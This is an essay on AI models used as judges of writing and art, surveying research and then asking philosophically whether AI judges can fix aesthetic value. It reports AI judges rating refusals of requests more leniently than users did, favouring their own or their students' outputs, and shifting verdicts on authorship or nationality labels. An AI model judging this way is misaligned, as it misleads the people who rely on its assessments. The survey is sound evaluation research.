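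Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was unevenly spread. Llama 3.3 70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although this figure comes from only 58 questions.

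In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections of sentences instead of written answers. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model chose 20 that would work together in a story, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then scored the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Because every sentence came from the same pool, no judge could favour its own way of writing.

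Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The gap averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges, both before and after the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. It fell to 0.003 only when they also excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar marks.

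*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found a more persistent effect. It compares the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the ranks outside judges gave it. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even after the researchers accounted for the order of the answers and how generously each judge scored. The answer's quality can't explain this difference, because all the judges assessed the same answer. The difference could arise because a model makes the same error when writing and when judging. For example, a model trained on outdated advice about a drug will tend both to give that advice and to approve of it. Even then, the verdict on an answer would depend on which model judged it.

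The early figures for self-preference were therefore probably much too high, but some judges seem to favour their own written answers. Chae and colleagues may have found no self-preference because their task removed the wording, which could be what these judges respond to.

### Models trained on the judge's output

A judge can also favour answers it did not write. Developers often train a small "student" model on text from a larger one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours its own student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers to more than a thousand new questions.

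Let s be the student of judge S, let t be the student of judge T, and let W(s, S) be the share of comparisons between the students that S awards to s. The researchers' *preference leakage score* simplifies to:

½ · [ (W(s, S) − W(s, T)) / (W(s, S) + W(s, T)) + (W(t, T) − W(t, S)) / (W(t, T) + W(t, S)) ]

If each judge prefers its own student in 60 per cent of comparisons and the other student in 40 per cent, the score is 20 per cent. The measure controls for quality, because a student that simply wrote better answers would win equally often with both judges and the score would be zero.

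With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score was 23.6 per cent for student models based on Mistral 7B and 27.9 per cent for those based on Qwen 2.5 14B. With GPT-4o and Llama as judges, it was close to zero for both, so the effect depends heavily on the pair of judges. The effect also weakened as the judge became less closely related to the student's teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell to 8.9 per cent when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8 per cent when they came from older series.

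The score also depended on the kind of training. It was 5.2 per cent when the large models only chose between pairs of answers for the students to learn from, instead of writing the answers. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' work, but a small classifier could tell which of the three large models had taught a student 82.4 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The students had evidently picked up features of style that affected the verdict.

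### Refusals, stories and new versions

AI judges also differ from people over answers that refuse a request. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better reply. An *ethical refusal* declines a request as harmful or improper, while a *technical refusal* cites a limitation such as having no access to current news.

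| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers that won | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusals that won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals that won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Effect of an ethical refusal on the chance of winning | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Effect of a technical refusal on the chance of winning | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |

The raw percentages exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties and so recorded more wins for every kind of answer. The last two rows are more informative because they compare refusals with ordinary answers rated by the same judge, controlling for each answer's length and how closely it matched the request. Both AI judges penalised ethical refusals less than users did, but neither was more lenient than users towards technical ones.

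Pasch suggests that safety training leads AI judges to reward ethical refusals. This would explain why the leniency doesn't extend to technical refusals, but he did not test it by varying the judges' training. Unlike the AI judges, the users had asked the questions and wanted answers, so people who rated strangers' conversations might have been more forgiving. Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the models judged refusals correctly.

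The evidence on literary taste is thinner. In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, Otsuka (2025) asked six AI systems to score ten new stories in seven separate sessions on one day. The systems ranked the stories differently and emphasised different qualities in their comments. NotebookLM gave the same marks every time, while Gemini 2.5's rankings were almost unrelated from one session to another, with an average correlation of 0.10. A judge with settled taste should rank the stories similarly on rereading them, so the results are better evidence of taste for Grok 3, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.83, than for Gemini. The study used only ten stories, all written with AI assistance, so it is weak evidence about literature in general.

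Verdicts can also change when a company updates a judge. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and of Gemini on the same research papers. The share of papers the judge would accept fell by 52 percentage points for Claude and 53 for Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance cannot account for the drop.

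A new version of an AI judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that marked essays. Severity changed in all five, but the direction and size of the change varied, even between updates from the same company. The models ran on a commercial platform, so changes to the platform's software may have contributed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 verdicts, shows that an update can change not only how harsh an AI judge is, but also how it responds to a particular criterion or how finely it distinguishes good work from bad. Users often can't undo these changes by adding the same amount to every score. For example, if two essays have changed places in the ranking, this correction won't restore their old order.

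### The same text under different labels

An AI judge can also give the same text a different verdict when only the stated author changes. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt gave no source, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, sometimes of a given nationality, or to an AI model.

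When the prompt named no source, average agreement was generally above 90 per cent, whichever model had written the statements. Agreement fell when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". The largest fall was in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The effect of nationality depended on the topic, since DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese authors.

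*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested judgements of style rather than agreement with a statement. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote its own version of 30 of the retellings, which were taken from an English translation. Judges saw both versions, with no authorship labels, correct labels or reversed labels, and chose the one that better fitted the required style. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI-written version.

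| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversing the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 AI models, judging texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The labels affected the AI judges about two and a half times as much as they affected people. The original labels named Queneau, and the effect on the AI judges was about as large with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so his fame doesn't seem to explain it. The effect was also about as large when the label described the machine as "an award-winning AI". Haverals and Martin think the models acquired a bias against machine creativity from their training texts and from human preferences. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the labels, not the training, so it can't show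 where the bias came from.

The AI judges' reasons changed along with their choices. For the version in Cockney dialect, they chose GPT-4's text 23 per cent of the time when it was labelled correctly and 90 per cent of the time when it was labelled as human. With correct labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the "deep commitment" of the other text, a translation full of phonetic spellings. With the labels reversed, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible". The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not show what caused the choice.

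Since there is no single correct way to write Cockney, neither opinion is clearly wrong. Another exercise required avoiding the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4's text broke the rule nine times, and the human translation never did. Labelling GPT-4's text as human led the AI judges to overlook this fault, and they chose the text 64 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent under the correct label. People became less likely to choose it under the human label.

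In the larger experiment, each of the 14 models compared the same two texts under correct and reversed labels. Reversing the labels changed the choice in 32.5 per cent of 5,846 cases. Some of these changes may have been random, because AI judges don't always repeat their verdicts. But when a judge used the same criterion to support a different text, it favoured whichever text was labelled human at least 85 per cent of the time, which chance would not produce.

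In a second experiment by Chae and colleagues, however, AI judges favoured work they were told was their own over work attributed to another AI. The researchers labelled sets of story ingredients "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The first label raised the average mark by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whichever model had made the selection. Without labels, the same judges showed almost no self-preference.

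The size and direction of the effect varied between judges. Claude Opus 4.7 gave selections 0.28 points more when they were labelled as its own than when they were unlabelled, and about the same when they were labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did not change its marks for selections labelled as its own, but took 0.34 points off those labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its marks for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

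Other studies did not find that judges favour work labelled as their own. Three of Germani and Spitale's four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to them. In the medical study, showing the models' names reduced self-preference by about 8 per cent. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but AI judges do not seem to consistently favour work labelled as their own.

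### Separating the label from the judge

An experimenter can measure both influences at once by giving two judges the same text under each of two labels. Suppose the text is a short poem and each judge marks it out of ten. The numbers below are invented, and each represents an average over many runs, so that random variation is not mistaken for an effect.

| Invented marks for one poem | "By a human author" | "By an AI model" | Label effect |
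|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Judge effect (A minus B) | 2 | 0 | |

The label effect, read along the rows, is 3 points for Judge A and 1 for Judge B, or 2 on average. The judge effect, read down the columns, is 2 points under the human label and 0 under the AI label, or 1 on average. The poem and its actual history are the same in all four cases, so neither effect can come from them.

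If Judge B took a point off every mark, the judge effect would change, because it includes any difference in severity, but the label effect would not, because it is measured by comparing each judge's marks under different labels. The two effects also interact, since the label changes Judge A's marks more than Judge B's. An experimenter who tested the judges only under the AI label would have seen them give the poem the same mark, and might have concluded that they were interchangeable.

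## Whether the dispositions of AI judges can help to fix value

Suppose an AI judge marks the entries for an essay prize. It gives one essay 9 out of 10, but after its developer retrains it, it gives the unchanged essay 4. Repeated runs confirm both marks, and most other essays keep theirs, so neither chance nor a harsher scale explains the drop. Whether the essay has become worse depends on what fixes its value.

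| What fixes the essay's value | What the new mark implies |
|---|---|
| The essay itself, or the essay and its history | The value is the same, and at least one mark is wrong |
| The responses of human readers as they actually are | The value is the same, and each mark is at best a prediction of those responses |
| The responses of whichever evaluators exist in the situation (the flexible reading) | The value may have fallen, if AI judges count as evaluators |
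| The responses of each judge separately | Both marks may be correct, each for the judge that gave it |

If something other than the AI judge fixes the value, the judge's marks are only evidence of it, and a later mark need not cancel an earlier one. Suppose the spring version gives high marks to 80 per cent of good essays and 20 per cent of poor ones, while the autumn version gives them to 60 per cent of good essays and 10 per cent of poor ones. If an essay gets a high mark in spring, the odds that it is good are multiplied by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If it then gets a low mark in autumn, they are multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the odds started even and the two versions err independently, the essay still has a 64 per cent chance of being good.

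On the flexible reading, an AI judge can affect value indirectly even if human responses fix it. Publishers might use the judge to choose what to print, and readers who grew up reading those books might come to like different essays. An essay's value would then change because the readers had changed.

On a judge-relative view, nobody has to decide whether the retrained model is still the same judge. Kölbel allows the correct verdict to vary between times as well as between people, so 9 could be right in spring and 4 in autumn. But this doesn't tell the organisers who should win, because they would first have to choose a judge. The view also assumes that an AI judge has the kind of response that makes a verdict correct, just as AI judges matter on the flexible reading only if they count as evaluators. Hume's account of the good critic is an obvious test of whether they count.

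### Hume's qualifications

A language model seems well qualified to judge literature at first, because its developers train it on more literature and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it has no friends or rivals among writers. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) adds that developers tune models on the combined preferences of thousands of human raters, "effectively industrializing Hume's standard".

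This comparison works only if the raters are good critics, and Hume thought that few people were. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) warns that developers often train models on clicks, shares and preference data that reflect what holds people's attention. Combining preferences for whatever holds attention, including outrage, gives a popular taste, which Hume distinguished from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

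For Hume, practice meant repeated acquaintance with works of the relevant kind. A model trained on thousands of novels has something comparable for fiction, but for pictures it may have learned how critics write without learning to see what they see. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) had models criticise 1,227 photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for advice, and measured how closely the critiques resembled forum members' own. The resemblance barely changed when the models had only the title and the photographer's description, without the photograph.

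This is partly a fault in the measure, which depended heavily on a critique's length and general style. Asking the models for shorter critiques raised the resemblance. Still, someone who could write much the same review without tasting the wine has not shown the delicacy of Sancho's kinsmen. The models also commented on nearly every aspect of a photograph, while people picked out a few, and the smaller models often presented likely flaws as deliberate choices. The most capable models did identify the defect and answer the photographer's question, so some of these failings may disappear as models improve.

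AI judges can perceive the same things in two answers and still rank them differently, even though their training on comparisons between answers might seem to meet Hume's requirement of comparison. Ghiasvand and colleagues had four AI judges choose between critiques written by humans and by smaller models. On identical pairs, the judges preferred the model's critique between 9 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the judge, yet they largely agreed about how similar the two critiques were in substance. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When AI judges picked opposite winners, their agreement about humour was still 92 per cent, although it fell to 60 per cent for internal consistency. Hume expected even good critics to differ in this way about Ovid and Horace, but the more judges differ, the less of a joint verdict they give.

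AI judges do worst on freedom from prejudice. Haverals and Martin found that authorship labels swayed AI judges even more than they swayed people. Organisers can partly solve this by hiding the author's name. But they shouldn't hide everything about an essay's origin, because Hume's critic must also know the audience and purpose of a work. A judge that isn't told a speech was written for a funeral may mark it down for having no jokes.

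### A judge without pleasure

Even a model that met all these conditions might feel nothing when it read a poem. Whether this matters depends on what the critic's feeling is for. On Windsor's interpretation, Hume's critics are measuring devices that detect a work's fitness to please human minds. They do this by feeling pleasure, but another device might detect the same fitness without feeling any, as a thermometer registers heat without feeling warm. An AI judge could then stand in for a critic. Its verdicts would still have to match what pleases humans, so retraining it could change its accuracy but not which poems were beautiful.

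If the response helps to make a verdict correct, the lack of feeling is a more serious problem. Kölbel's schema requires a judge to be disposed to have a certain experience. In a note, he considers a blind person who calls a painting beautiful. Because favourable conditions never occur for her, the claim that she would enjoy the painting under those conditions is only vacuously true, and so is the claim that she would dislike it. If such claims were enough to give her a disposition, the painting would be both beautiful and ugly for her. The same difficulty arises for a model that never feels anything. It seems better to say that the model has no such disposition, and so is never correct, by this schema, to call a thing beautiful.

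Kölbel allows people to judge something without experiencing it. Someone who knows which beans and method produced a cup of coffee may correctly infer that it is delicious before tasting it. But she is inferring that it would please *her*. A model that feels no pleasure has none of its own to predict, so its verdict can only be a prediction about someone else's pleasure.

If the schema replaced the experience with the act of giving a high score, any scoring program would be a correct judge of beauty, even one that counted commas. A theory based on desire, such as Lewis's, may accommodate AI judges more easily, since some philosophers would count any state that guides behaviour in the right way as a desire. But AI judges would still add little, because on López de Sa's reading of Lewis, the evaluators are those disposed to value the matter exactly as the speaker does. A model that agreed with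 the speaker would only repeat her verdict, and a model that stopped agreeing after retraining would no longer be one of her evaluators.

### Many copies and few critics

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of expert judges. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) credits him with anticipating research on the wisdom of crowds, because he thought two expert judges were better than one. A company can run a thousand copies of an AI judge at once. If each copy counted as a critic, the company would have a larger panel of critics than any academy has.

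The advantage of a second critic is that she may notice what the first one missed. Statisticians measure how much of this advantage a panel has by its *effective* number of votes. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the number is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

When the judges' errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and every vote counts in full. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, φ is 1 and the panel counts as one vote.

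| Average correlation of errors | Effective votes from 9 judges | Effective votes from 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Models from different developers were nearly as closely correlated as models from the same one, so mixing developers did little to reduce the correlation.

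Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on similar tasks. People share errors too, but apparently fewer than AI judges do. These tasks have answers that most people accept, so the figures may not apply to taste, but shared errors still limit how much evidence extra judges add. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that there is a limit to the independent evidence extra judges can add if errors are equally and positively correlated for every pair of judges.

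Copies of one model are an extreme case because they share the same training. Averaging their marks removes any chance variation between runs but leaves every error that comes from that training. A thousand copies are more like one critic who rereads an essay a thousand times than like a thousand critics. Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence until somebody shows that they could have disagreed. *SAGE* (2026), for instance, reports over 94 per cent agreement among AI evaluators of literature but leaves open whether the result holds across different families of models. Homer's reputation has better support, because the readers who admired him in Athens and Paris differed in language, religion and government.

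Letting AI judges fix value also raises a problem about copies. If an essay's value depended on what most evaluators would approve of, a company could make the essay better by running more copies of a judge that approved of it. Counting each set of dispositions only once, however many judges share it, could avoid this. But two people with the same taste seem to count as two, perhaps because each can enjoy the essay, and that reason would not apply to copies that enjoy nothing.

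### Upbringing and training

Even if the AI judge gave the autumn mark only because its developer trained it that way, that alone doesn't discredit the mark, since human judges are also products of their training. Hullman and her co-authors point out that the way people interpret art in museums is a practice that art historians and critics developed over time, not something innate. If having a history discredited a verdict, it would also discredit the verdicts of Hume's critics, since practice is one of their qualifications.

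Deliberate choice alone doesn't distinguish a model's dispositions from a critic's taste. A developer chooses a model's dispositions, and nobody designs a critic's taste from scratch, but parents and teachers deliberately shape children's taste, and Kölbel notes that an adult can follow a training programme to change her own responses.

What matters more is the aim of the training and whether the resulting verdicts depend on merit. Suppose a developer wants its own company's essays to win and trains a judge to give them high marks. If the judge would give these essays a high mark whether they were good or bad, then:

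P(high mark | good essay) = P(high mark | bad essay)

The mark therefore doesn't change the probability that the essay is good. Another developer might train a judge on the considered verdicts of experienced critics, and that judge's marks could be good evidence. Since both judges were trained, the reason to ignore the first judge's marks is its developer's aim rather than the training itself.

Even developers who don't intend to favour anyone make choices that change verdicts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, discusses research by Balagopalan and colleagues on models that moderate social media. A developer can train such a model on people's answers about whether a post contains hate speech, or about whether it breaks a rule against hate speech. People are more lenient when asked about the rule, so a model trained on their answers about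 content will flag posts that they would have allowed. If the organisers don't know which question the developer asked, they may mistake the result of that choice for a fact about the post, or the essay.

A developer can alter thousands of a model's verdicts overnight, perhaps without telling anyone who relies on them. Kölbel observes that we regard people who change their taste too quickly, or for no good reason, as inauthentic. A critic who reversed herself whenever her employer asked would soon lose her readers. But a developer who finds a prejudice in a model can also try to remove it by retraining. When a model's verdicts are evidence of value, the remedy is therefore to keep the old version, disclose the changes and test the new version on cases that people already understand well.

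That remedy isn't available if the judge's dispositions *fix* value, because the tests would then have nothing to get right. The developer who retrained the judge over the summer would have made the essay worse without touching it. Propagandists raise a similar problem for theories that rely on human responses, but a defender of those theories can exclude people whom the propaganda has deceived. A retrained model need not be mistaken about anything in the essay, so it can't be excluded on the same grounds. Fixing the standard rigidly on AI judges as they are now doesn't help either, since there seems to be no reason to choose the spring version over the autumn one, or one company's model over another's. People who fix the standard on human responses at least have a reason for that choice, since humans are the ones who will read and enjoy the essays.

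### The production history of a verdict

A verdict is also made by someone or something. Suppose a critic reads the essay, thinks about it and writes a page explaining why it deserves 9. A model that predicts what she would write produces the same page, word for word. We can ask whether the two pages, which are as alike as the two *Toledos*, are equally good verdicts.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that in a court they would not be. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can calculate what ink a human judge's printer will put on the page. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts the same ruling from patterns in earlier texts. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully cite only particles, and the monster only patterns of words. Neither answer even attempts to justify the payment, and Tom could reasonably leave with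 a chuckle. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A legal ruling should rest on a rationale, meaning reasons that at least aim to justify it.
2. An AI judge reaches its ruling through statistical correlations, by predicting what people would decide or accept.
3. Correlations of this kind do not even aim to justify a ruling.
4. So an AI judge's ruling lacks the rationale it should have, even if every word matches a good human judge's ruling.

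The legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds that AI judges will be good enough once they can write persuasive arguments for their decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that an onlooker could also invent a justification after the fact, and that the decision still wouldn't have been based on it. He adds that in many cases no outcome is uniquely right beforehand, and an outcome is right partly because a defensible process led to it. A process that decides by correlation can't help make an outcome right in this way.

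The weakest step is the claim that correlation excludes reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers the objection that human rulings come from brain activity, which doesn't justify anything either. He answers that conscious reasoning arises from this activity and justifies the rulings. A defender of AI judges can similarly say that the calculations inside a model justify nothing, but that the model as a whole may respond to reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, however, holds that the statistical process is already the higher level and that only the electrical activity in the circuits lies below it.

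Researchers could partly test this by giving the judge an essay with an invalid argument, repairing only that argument and seeing whether the mark rises. They could then change the font or the author's name and see whether the mark stays the same. If the judge passed such tests on a wide range of essays, its marks would depend on the validity of arguments. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could call this one more correlation. But he says that a human judge who applies rules mechanically meets his standard, and that his argument doesn't assume machines lack consciousness or understanding. It is then hard to see what that human judge has that a machine reliably following the same rule would lack. He also admits that juries, which give no reasons, are a powerful objection, and that he may have to limit his conclusion to trials without them.

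His point about process still holds despite these replies. If the organisers promised that a panel would read every essay but instead use a model that predicts the panel's marks, a contestant has grounds for complaint, however accurate the model is. Her complaint is about how they treated her, not the merit of her essay. If the critic and the model are equally reliable, their identical pages are equally good *evidence* of that merit. So how a verdict was produced can affect its authority without affecting the value of the thing judged.

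Ebrahimi Afrouzi exempts literary criticism because he thinks the rationale behind a review doesn't matter, so an editor could print the monster's prediction of a critic's review. He seems to dismiss the rationale too quickly, since many readers want to know what the critic thought after reading the book. *Hume's Aesthetic Standard* (Galgut 2012) compares Hume's ideal critics to judges in certain common-law traditions. If the comparison is good, criticism may need a rationale for some of the same reasons as law does.

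### Properties that a model's score defines

Ebrahimi Afrouzi has no objection to breathalysers and traffic lights, because they make no legal demands. The law demands that drivers stop at a red light, and the light only supplies a fact that the law mentions. An AI judge can have the same role. The organisers might announce that every essay scoring above 8 with a particular model will reach the final round. They can define the required property in two ways, where s(x) is the score of essay x, averaged over many runs with a fixed prompt:

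Named version: x qualifies if and only if s_spring(x) > 8

Current version: x qualifies if and only if s_current(x) > 8

The essay from the spring still has the named-version property in autumn, because that version would still give it a 9. It has lost the current-version property, although its text is the same. Both properties are real and depend on a judge, and either can matter a great deal to an essay's author.

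It doesn't follow that either is a kind of goodness. Anyone can define such a property with any program and any threshold, just as Vallentyne could define squareness by the responses of imaginary beings. One can also know that an essay scored above 8 and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Developers ask this whenever they check a judge's scores for mistakes, and there would be no mistakes to find if a good essay were simply one that scored well.

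The two ideas also work differently in an argument. Kölbel contrasts "beautiful" with "my favourite painting". If Marta calls the *Toledo* beautiful, Leo can disagree, but if she calls it her favourite painting, he can't contradict her by naming his own favourite. Similarly, one model can give the essay 9 and another can give it 4 without the two reports contradicting each other. But people who call the essay good disagree, at least in the conversation, with people who call it poor, and neither score settles their disagreement.

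A definition can come closer to goodness if it mentions the right features. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* defines taste as the ability to tell good from bad under an explicit rubric of craft, coherence and fitness for the brief. These are plausible merits in a poster, and readers can dispute the rubric because they can see it. But then those merits make the poster good, and the model's score is a way to find out whether the poster has them.

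Communities can also give a score authority by agreeing to use it. If the contestants agree that the essay with the highest score wins the prize, then it wins, just as the team with more goals wins a football match. The losing team's supporters can accept the result and still say, sometimes correctly, that their side played better.
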